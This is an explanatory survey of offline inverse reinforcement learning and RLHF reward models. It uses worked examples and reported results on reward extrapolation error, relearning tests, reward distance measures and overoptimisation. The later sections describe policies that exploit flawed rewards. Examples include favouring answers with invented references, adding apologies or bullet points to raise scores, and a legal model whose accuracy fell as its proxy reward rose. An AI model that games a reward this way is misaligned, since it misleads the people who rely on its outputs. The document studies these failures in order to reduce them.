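To compare two individual trips, the learner subtracts one trip's total reward from the other's in the same way. It can then search for a reward that satisfies all the inequalities, using only data collected in advance. Unlike declared levels, comparisons can contradict one another. If one rater rates the first trip a point higher than the second and another rates the second a point higher than the first, no reward satisfies both, so the learner at least detects that something is wrong.

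Comparisons can also mislead a learner that has no demonstrations. Kim and colleagues construct an example with a best action, a middling one and a bad one. Raters correctly rank the best action above the bad one, and they correctly rank two demonstrators who mostly choose the middling action above the bad action too. No rater compares the best action with the middling one. A standard ranking method, which has a fixed total reward to distribute, gives all of it to the middling action because that explains more of the comparisons. If the learner also has a demonstrator who is known to be optimal and always takes the best action, the inequality for that demonstrator rules this reward out.

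## Do rewards learned offline work when a new agent is trained on them?

At the junction, a reward function is just four numbers. A walking robot has a continuous range of joint angles and speeds, so nobody can list all its states. Researchers instead use a neural network that takes any state and action and outputs a reward, even if the recordings contain nothing similar. A network trained only on trips down the main road still outputs a reward for being stuck, but the data don't constrain that reward. Suppose it is 20 and the other rewards are correct. The shortcut is then worth −1 + 2 + 16 = 17, compared with 8 for the main road, so an agent trained on this network would choose the shortcut in order to get stuck.

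*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem reward extrapolation error. The learned reward may fit the demonstrations but misguide an agent in situations they don't cover. The paper attributes this error to the narrow coverage of expert demonstrations and the flexibility of neural networks, and adds that the ambiguity of rewards makes it worse.

*TW-CRL* (2025) shows the error in a simulated maze with traps. Three established IRL methods gave high rewards only to states from successful demonstrations and did not identify traps that the demonstrations never reached. The paper's own method also learns from failed runs and gives low rewards to states that are common in them. The learner would need recordings of someone getting stuck to use this method at the junction.

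### How CLARE makes the reward cautious

CLARE was an early attempt to reduce this error with offline data alone. It uses a small set of expert data and a second set of "diverse" data from a worse policy, and works as follows:

1. It trains several neural networks on all the data to predict the next state. Each network also outputs how uncertain its prediction is, and CLARE takes the largest of these uncertainties as the model's error for that state and action.
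2. It gives each recorded state-action pair a weight. Expert pairs start with equal weights and diverse pairs with none. CLARE then sets the weight of every pair with an uncertainty above a threshold $u$ to zero, and spreads the weight this frees evenly over all the pairs below the threshold.
3. It lets the current policy act inside the learned model. It then raises the reward of the weighted pairs and lowers the reward of whatever the policy did.
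4. It improves the policy under the new reward, still inside the model, and returns to step 3.

With $w(s,a)$ for the weights, step 3 reduces the loss

$$L(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} w(s,a)\, r(s,a) + \psi(r)$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned model and $\psi$ discourages extreme rewards. If the policy finds an unrecorded place where the network's reward is too high, it goes there in the model, and the next update lowers that reward. This is a form of pessimism, and CLARE builds it into the reward itself.

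Suppose a dataset has 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 diverse pairs, and 4,000 of each fall below the threshold. Excluding the other 1,000 expert pairs frees 20% of the weight. CLARE divides this equally among the remaining 8,000 pairs, so the diverse data get 10% of the total.

Yue and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy's return falls short of the expert's. If no true reward exceeds 1 in size, and $J$ is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, then

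$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \tfrac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_{\text{model}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{match}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{sample}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average error where the policy goes, $\epsilon_{\text{match}}$ is the difference between the policy's visits in the model and the expert's visits in the data, and $\epsilon_{\text{sample}}$ is the sampling error in the expert data. The learned reward doesn't appear in the bound. A policy could satisfy the bound by copying the expert closely, whatever reward it was trained on, so the theorem supports CLARE as an imitation method but gives no direct guarantee about the reward.

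Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The main goal in each test was to move forward quickly. The data came from D4RL, a public collection of recordings of agents of different quality. Each test used 10,000 state-action pairs, either all from an expert or half from an expert and half from a worse agent. The table gives average returns for some of the tests.

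| Robot and data | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning | MOMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, expert and random | 2,874 | 257 | 18 | −525 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert and random | 1,114 | 124 | −87 | −11 |
| Walker2d, expert only | 4,991 | 2,445 | 1,666 | 23 |
| Hopper, expert only | 2,605 | 2,854 | 1,436 | 35 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert only | 4,975 | 3,751 | 242 | 0 |

IQ-Learn is an offline method that represents the reward and the policy through a single action-value function. CLARE beat it and the other methods in 11 of the 12 tests, although on Half-Cheetah CLARE scored less than half of the expert's 10,749. The most informative comparison is with MOMAX, which combines ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with a pessimistic policy-learning algorithm and failed almost completely. This suggests that pessimistic policy learning isn't enough if the reward is unconstrained outside the data.

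CLARE's results also depend on the threshold $u$. Lowering it makes the method more cautious. This improved performance in the tests, but the effect varied between tasks, so Yue and colleagues treat $u$ as a setting to tune. Tuning it offline would be difficult, because the learner has no true reward with which to compare different values.

### A reward under which the expert's actions are likely

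Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, also learn a dynamics model from mixed data, but they choose the reward by maximum likelihood. For reward parameters $\theta$, let $\pi_\theta$ be the best policy inside the model when the agent receives

$$r_\theta(s,a) + U(s,a) + \text{a bonus for acting unpredictably}$$

The term $U$ is a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. The learner then looks for the $\theta$ that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable under $\pi_\theta$:

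$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The algorithm alternates small improvements to the policy with small updates to the reward, which avoids solving for the best policy at every step. Each reward update raises the reward along one expert trajectory and lowers it along one trajectory that the current policy produces in the model.

In this method, the diverse data train only the dynamics model, while in CLARE they also shape the reward. Unlike CLARE, Zeng and colleagues' method also keeps the pessimism in $U$, separate from the learned reward $r_\theta$. The reward therefore stays closer to a description of what the expert wants, but anyone who trains a new agent on $r_\theta$ has to add their own protection against poorly covered states.

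Zeng and colleagues prove that the dynamics data need to cover only the states and actions the expert visits. With enough such data, the likelihood of the reward their method finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Like CLARE's bound, this guarantee concerns behaviour and doesn't help the learner choose among rewards that predict the same actions.

Their experiments used three of the same robots, 5,000 expert demonstrations, and D4RL data of three qualities for the dynamics model.

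| Robot and dynamics data | Zeng and colleagues | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium and expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 959 | 5,384 |
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |

The new method scored highest on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with every kind of data, but another method beat it on Hopper each time. Zeng and colleagues describe the gap as small where their method didn't win, which is fair for two of the Hopper tests. With medium data, however, their method scored about 20% below ValueDICE, an imitation method that tries to match how often the expert visits each state and action. The scores varied a lot between runs, though.

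CLARE scored surprisingly low here on Half-Cheetah with expert and medium data, at 841 compared with 4,889 in its own paper. The data mixes differ, and Zeng and colleagues explain that when diverse data far outnumber expert data, CLARE learns to match the whole dataset instead of the expert. This is plausible given how CLARE assigns weights. If the earlier example had a million diverse pairs below the threshold instead of 4,000, they would receive almost all of the 20% that CLARE redistributes. CLARE's published scores therefore may not apply to large, mixed datasets.

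### Methods without a world model

A learned dynamics model is expensive to train and adds errors of its own, so two methods from 2025 do without one. *BiCQL-ML* alternates between an action-value function $Q$ and a reward. It learns $Q$ for the current reward with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that the data don't contain. It then moves the reward towards

$$Q(s,a) - \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')$$

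This is the equation for action values, solved for the reward. If $Q$ fitted the current reward exactly, on average the expression would just return that reward and nothing would change. What moves the reward is the conservative penalty, which for a recorded action $a$ is proportional to

$$\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) = -\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the Boltzmann policy for $Q$. Reducing the penalty therefore makes the recorded actions more probable. If the dataset includes poor demonstrators, it makes their actions more probable too.

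The paper proves that its procedure converges, but the proof assumes an update that directly maximises the expert's likelihood. As the paper points out, this likelihood doesn't depend on the reward when $Q$ is held fixed, so it's unclear whether the theorem applies to the algorithm in the experiments.

Those experiments used four MuJoCo robots and either one or ten expert trajectories. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did better than behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and a method called DAC on three robots, while ValueDICE did slightly better on the fourth, Half-Cheetah. With ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or beat all the others. The paper reports these results only as learning curves. It doesn't compare BiCQL-ML with CLARE or with the method of Zeng and colleagues, so we can't tell which of those three is best.

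Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, use a simpler idea, which is to reward an agent for being where the expert often goes. They describe each state and action by a list of features, $\phi(s,a)$, and train a network to predict the discounted sum of the features that the expert will meet from there on:

$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[M(s',a')\big]$$

The reward is the length of this vector, $\lVert M(s,a)\rVert_2$. To limit extrapolation error, the method adds random noise to recorded states and actions and trains the network to give these altered pairs a lower reward. The lower reward is the original reward multiplied by $\exp(-d/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the original pair and $\sigma$ is a setting, so at $d = \sigma^2$ the reward falls to 37% of the original.

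They gave this reward to two existing offline reinforcement learning algorithms and compared the resulting agents with agents trained on the true reward. The table shows scores for one of the algorithms, SparseQL. For the first three tasks, a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. The last two are object-handling tasks whose datasets contain no true reward.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | True reward | SR-Reward |
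|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 105 | 106 | 106 |
| Walker2d | 71 | 84 | 74 |
| Hammering a nail | 114 | 71 | 117 |
| Stacking cubes | 51 | – | 71 |
| Turning a tap | 20 | – | 52 |

SR-Reward clearly beat cloning on the harder tasks. In tests with 10, 50, 100 and 500 demonstrations, its scores fell when there was less data, but scores with the true reward fell about as much.

The hammering result shows why these scores can't measure whether a reward is correct. The scores are totals of the true reward, so no reward could be more accurate than the true one by this standard. SR-Reward was easier to learn from than the true reward, probably because it keeps the agent close to the demonstrations. Azad and colleagues instead take the result as a sign of how hard it is to design rewards by hand.

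The reward is also a larger version of the imitation reward and has the same weakness when conditions change. Azad and colleagues warn that it may be too high far from the demonstrations, where their noisy examples don't reach, which could mislead an agent that explores. They also tested each agent in the simulator every 10,000 training steps and reported the best version, which a learner without access to the environment couldn't do.

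### Inferring the reward from a diffusion policy

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids alternating between learning a reward and learning a policy. The method first trains a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by starting from random noise and correcting it in small steps. The network learns which direction to move an action to make it more like the expert's. If an expert driver would steer at 3 degrees and the current value is 5, the direction it gives is towards lower angles.

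For a maximum-entropy expert, this direction also gives the slope of the action value. If the entropy bonus is measured against a uniform choice of actions, then

$$\nabla_a \log \pi^E(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. The method fits a $Q$-function to these slopes and also requires recorded actions to have higher values than slightly altered ones. It then estimates the value of each state, adjusts both sets of values by an offset that depends on the state, and subtracts the discounted value of the next state from $Q$ to get the reward.

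The offset is necessary because slopes show how actions in the same state compare but not how good the state is. Cao and colleagues' result implies that the expert's action probabilities can't determine the offset, so the method needs another constraint to choose it. If the offset is wrong by $c(s)$, the reward is wrong by $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$, which is a form of potential shaping.

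Chen and colleagues report that their method matches or beats the best existing methods at recovering rewards in maze, kitchen, pen-turning and block-pushing tasks, and that in most settings it trains two to three times faster than the fastest of them. The speed is useful in practice, but it doesn't reduce the ambiguity about the true reward, because the method uses the same evidence about the expert as the others.

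### When the reward works only for the agent that helped train it

Many of the scores above are returns of a policy that the algorithm trained alongside the reward. Such a policy can get a good return even when the learned reward is bad, for two reasons.

An agent rewarded for copying the expert can earn the expert's return. On Half-Cheetah, the expert runs fast, so an agent that successfully imitates it also runs fast, even if its reward has nothing to do with speed.

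The reward also keeps changing during training. When the policy reaches states where the reward is too high, the next update corrects it, so by the end the reward has been corrected only along the path this policy took. A new agent that starts from random behaviour takes a different path and may run into errors that the first agent never encountered or had already passed.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) test for this by freezing the learned reward, training a new agent (the relearner) on it from scratch, and measuring that agent's return under the true reward. They compare it with the sampler, the agent that trained alongside the reward. If the relearner does much worse than the sampler, the reward didn't capture the task. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that fails this test has learned a policy, with the reward as a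 temporary aid.

Their rewards came from comparisons between pairs of short recordings instead of from demonstrations. A program generated the comparisons from a known true reward, and the sampler could act in the environment to produce more recordings. On Half-Cheetah, the learner received 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, and the experimenters varied how long the sampler trained between rounds. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

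Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. With 8 million training steps in total, the sampler was good for most of training, so nearly all the comparisons were between good runs. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered bad, middling and good runs more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward from the longer training overfits to good behaviour and gives little guidance to a new agent, which must first pass through the bad and middling stages.

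This explanation is a hypothesis, but if it's right, offline IRL is especially at risk because expert demonstrations contain only good behaviour. It would also be another reason to add lower-quality data, as CLARE does.

A different kind of failure appeared in a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms with a narrow gap between them. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers spent most of their time there, so the data contained little about the outside room, and the learned reward was sometimes wrongly high in that room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was instead the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

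Averaging helps because networks trained on different samples of the data tend to agree where data is plentiful and make different errors elsewhere. If one of five networks outputs 20 for being stuck and the others output 0, the average is 4. At the junction, the shortcut would then be worth 4.2 instead of 17, and the agent would stay on the main road. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual score would not have shown the difference.

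McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple and that the same fixes may not work at a larger scale. They also mention earlier work by Tianwei Ni and colleagues in which relearners trained on rewards learned from demonstrations matched the expert, though that method could interact with the environment while it learned the reward.

### Retraining on rewards learned offline

Some of the offline papers above ran a version of this test, with encouraging results. Yue and colleagues trained a new agent online on CLARE's frozen reward. It learned well, and more steadily than an agent trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward being conservative by design. Their only evidence for this is a learning curve. BiCQL-ML's scores all come from policies trained on a frozen reward, because the method doesn't produce a policy of its own.

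Zeng and colleagues used a reward learned with one D4RL dataset to label the transitions in another, then trained an agent offline on the labelled data. The agent did about as well as one trained by running their whole method on the second dataset. This is an easier test than training online, because the agent learned with a pessimistic algorithm that kept it away from poorly covered states.

In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as program code that separates expert trajectories from others. On several tasks, agents trained on this reward matched agents trained on the true reward, while GAIL, a widely used imitation method, failed completely. Code may extrapolate better than a neural network because a rule such as "reward reaching the goal" also applies in places the data don't cover. But whether the rule is right still depends on the data and on the language model's assumptions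 about the task.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New agents trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the one used during the repair. The paper sensibly recommends training for the same number of steps, but a reward that works only for a fixed amount of training still contains errors that an agent trained for longer can exploit.

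All the offline IRL tests kept the robot and its physics the same. They show that a new agent can sometimes learn the old task from a learned reward, which is useful for switching to a better training algorithm. They don't test whether the reward still works after conditions change.

### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

Training a new agent is slow, and the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the distance between two reward functions directly. Such a measure has to ignore differences in scale and potential shaping.

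EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures the distance between two rewards. It first converts each reward to a standard form in which potential shaping makes no difference, then rescales both to the same size, and finally takes the average squared difference over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance between the true reward at the junction and a version with every number doubled is therefore 0.

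The choice of coverage distribution matters because two rewards can disagree completely about the shortcut and still have a small EPIC distance if the distribution contains almost no trips down it. McKinney and colleagues calculated EPIC distances with two distributions, one uniform over all possible transitions and one from a near-optimal policy. In a small grid world, they found that the distance to the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but relearners did no worse. A growing distance can thus reflect errors that don't affect what an agent learns.

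Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of measures called STARC in 2023 to connect distance more closely to regret. STARC also ignores redistribution of reward between an action's outcomes, and its distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret from using one reward in place of the other. To achieve this, it takes the dynamics into account. One version replaces each action's reward with its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average under some fixed policy, and then rescales. With a coin toss as the fixed policy, the results at the junction are:

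| Reward function | Main road, $q = 0.2$ | Shortcut, $q = 0.2$ | Main road, $q = 1$ | Shortcut, $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imitation reward | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At $q = 0.2$ the two rewards are identical after rescaling, so the distance between them is 0. Once the city clears the shortcut, they are exact opposites and the distance is at its maximum. A small distance therefore shows that a learned reward is safe to use under particular dynamics, but not that it is safe under others.

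Both measures require a known true reward, as does the relearning test if it scores the new agent by its true return. Researchers don't know the true rewards of real drivers or doctors, so they can't use these methods on recordings of them. They could still split the recordings in half, learn a reward from each half and measure how far apart the two rewards are. A large distance would show that at least one reward is wrong. A small distance would be weaker evidence that both are right, because if the recordings are a thousand identical trips down the main road, both halves can produce the imitation reward.

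## Why can a reward model that fits its data still mislead the system trained on it?

The most widely used learned rewards are probably those used to train language models. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from this fixed dataset to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which is the policy, so that its answers score higher.

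Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the loss that training reduces:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\big)$$

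If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13.

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and $\beta = 1$, so its predictions depend only on differences in score. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change these predictions, and the shift is harmless because the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

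Raters who never made mistakes would reveal less than raters who sometimes do, because in the framework of Skalse and colleagues their comparisons give only the order of the options. Three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 would then produce the same data as outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10. The order is enough to pick the best of several finished texts, but not to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two. The toss is worth 5 on average, which is more than 1 but less than 9.

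### Known dynamics, unknown judgements

When a language model writes plain text, the dynamics are known, so the learner can generate any answer and see exactly what it leads to. But it doesn't have a person's judgement of that answer, so the coverage problem here concerns the reward rather than the dynamics.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{1410}$ possible answers of 300 tokens, and any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, like the reward networks for robots in the previous section.

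When the model uses tools, the dynamics are unknown again, because the response to a command or an email depends on a computer or another person. Recordings in which nobody deletes a file don't show what deleting it would break. A person who compares two recordings also sees only how each one turned out, so a reckless command that happened to work may look better than a careful one. The sizes of the rewards matter here too, because the agent has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes.

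### Low average error does not ensure low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on a reward model can produce a bad policy even if the model is accurate on average over the kind of data it learned from, including new examples.

They measure the error of a learned reward $\hat r$ as its average distance from the true reward $r$ under the data distribution $D$, divided by the range of $r$. They put regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The theorem has two conditions:

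1. Some policy has a regret of at least $L$.
2. The states and actions that this policy visits have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$.

If both hold, there is a learned reward whose average error is at most $\varepsilon$ but whose optimal policy has a regret of at least $L$.

The proof constructs such a reward by raising the true reward to its maximum everywhere the bad policy goes and leaving it unchanged elsewhere. This affects a fraction of the data smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the average error stays below $\varepsilon$. The bad policy is optimal under the modified reward because it receives the maximum at every step.

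More data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem, because $\varepsilon$ is already the error over the whole distribution and not just over a finite sample. A smaller error helps only if the data cover everything. Fluri and colleagues show that if every state and action has a positive probability under $D$, a sufficiently small error does guarantee low regret. For a single choice among answers this is easy to derive. Let $y^*$ be the truly best answer, $\hat y$ the one with the highest learned score, $\bar e$ the average error in points, and $D_{\min}$ the probability of the rarest answer. Then

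$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \;\le\; |r(y^*) - \hat r(y^*)| + |\hat r(\hat y) - r(\hat y)| \;\le\; \frac{\bar e}{D_{\min}}$$

The first step uses the fact that $\hat y$ scores at least as high as $y^*$. With $10^{1410}$ possible answers, $D_{\min}$ is so small that the guarantee is useless for language models.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a reward function can have low error and still be misleading, but not that training will produce one like this. Whether training does so depends on what the network learns about rare answers.

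### A rare answer with too high a score

In a hypothetical dataset, 99.9% of the answers to one prompt are ordinary answers worth 1 point each, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 0.1% contain an impressive but invented reference. These are worth −4 points each, but the reward model gives them 2.

The average error is only $0.001 \times 6 = 0.006$ points, but a policy that maximises the score always gives the rare kind of answer and loses 5 points compared with an ordinary answer. The bound above allows a loss of up to $0.006 / 0.001 = 6$ points, so it is nearly tight.

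Testing the reward model on randomly drawn pairs of answers would hardly help, because only about 0.2% of pairs contain exactly one answer of the rare kind. A reward model that gets all of these pairs wrong loses only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and a test with 1,000 pairs would contain about two such pairs.

Developers usually limit the damage with a KL penalty, which is a cost for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model before RLHF. The policy maximises

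$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $b$ is the weight of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate the well-known solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/b}$$

If the reference model gives the rare kind of answer 0.1% of the time, the odds of getting that kind of answer after training are $e^{1/b}/999$. These answers become the majority when $b$ falls below $1/\ln 999$, or about 0.145.

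| Penalty weight $b$ | Share of rare answers | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.145 | 50% | 1.50 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.96 | −3.8 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | −4.0 |

The change is abrupt, but developers who see only the learned score see steady improvement. The safe value of $b$ also depends on numbers they don't know. If the reward model gave the rare kind of answer 3 points instead of 2, the threshold would double to 0.29. Making these answers ten times rarer helps only a little, lowering the threshold to about 0.109.

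The penalty also has a drawback, because it would hold the rare answers back just as much if they really were worth 2 points. Fluri and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't remove the general problem if every prompt has a bad enough answer that the reference model gives rarely enough.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible answers. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the highest score to the third, which is the worst and makes up 2% of the reference model's output. Here too, training moves probability onto the rare answer.

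Some errors do no harm at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks answers perfectly. What matters is whether the errors favour the answers that training moves towards, and the average error doesn't measure this. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) therefore bases its regret analysis on a tilted average of the squared error, which gives large errors extra weight:

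$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,t\,(r-\hat r)^2}\Big]$$

At $t = 0$ this is the ordinary mean squared error, 0.036 in our example. It rises to about 0.35 at $t = 0.1$ and about 22 at $t = 0.5$. It is a better warning sign, but estimating it requires true rewards for the rare answers, which the data lack.

### From causal confusion to overoptimisation

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score if it has learned to reward a feature that merely accompanied good answers. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated tasks in which they knew the true reward. Their reward models predicted unseen comparisons well, but agents trained on them often performed badly. Noise in the comparisons and irrelevant features that correlated with success made the problem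 worse. Training drove the agents away from the data and into situations where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An apology may well accompany a good correction, but a policy can add one to any answer.

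Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model that could score any answer. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a policy against these, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from the reference model. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then levelled off or fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

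We can see where this shape comes from by letting the ordinary answers in our example vary in value. Suppose half of them are worth 0.5 and half 1.5, and all are scored correctly. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score.

| $N$ | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 64 | 1.53 | 1.16 |
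| 512 | 1.70 | −0.70 |

A few samples are enough to find a good ordinary answer. After that, extra samples mostly raise the chance of including a rare answer that the reward model overrates, so the true reward can rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues that describes conditions under which the true reward instead rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

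Aouad and colleagues asked how the number of comparisons, $M$, affects the achievable gain. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model, its gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows that slowly. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. A divergence much larger than $\log(pM)$ brings no further gain, and it increases the risk of exploiting errors.

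The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model trained on noise-free comparisons, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test can't reliably distinguish it from the formula. On either curve, returns from more data of the same kind diminish quickly. The formula predicts that 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%. But the raters were simulated, and the experiment selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy.

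The reward model in the proof gives each answer the average true reward expected from the data. With such a model, the true reward levels off but never falls. Declines in true reward therefore come from reward models that give unfamiliar answers scores the data don't justify.

Accuracy can start to fall early in training, even as the proxy reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on a proxy reward for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

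### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a collection of comparisons with known answers. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2, the reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They checked whether scores on the benchmark predict how useful a reward model is. Like the relearning test for robots, this check evaluates a reward by the behaviour it produces.

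Benchmark scores predicted performance well in best-of-$N$ sampling. A language model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the test results was 0.87.

The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained model's performance was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about the same result as that version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse results, because they were built from a different language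 model than the one being trained or had learned from different prompts.

Both results probably look better than they would under heavier optimisation. Sixteen is a small number of samples, and in our example the true reward is still above 1.4 at that point. In the reinforcement learning runs, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (a saved version from some point in training), so their result excludes any decline after it.

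*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before they choose an answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost equal accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for example). The researchers used each one to train the same smaller language model, and the learned reward rose in both cases. The language model kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its test results collapsed with RRM-32B.

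The reward model's reasons for its choices may explain the difference. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but its reason is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on this judgement learns to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check whether the stated reasons matched reference reasons. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

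Across the reward models used to train policies, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's results. A stricter score, which requires both the right choice and the right reasons, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The policy's average rose from 53.9 to 61.7 with the larger of the reward models trained to meet the stricter standard, and to 59.4 with a reward model trained only to make the right choices.

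The correlations deserve caution because they rest on a handful of reward models, and one that fails badly can change them a lot. On HelpSteer3, accuracy ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which makes it hard to tell whether accuracy predicts outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference reasons and did the checking against them. The contrast between the two reward models is stronger evidence, because it shows directly that reward models with equal accuracy can have opposite outcomes.

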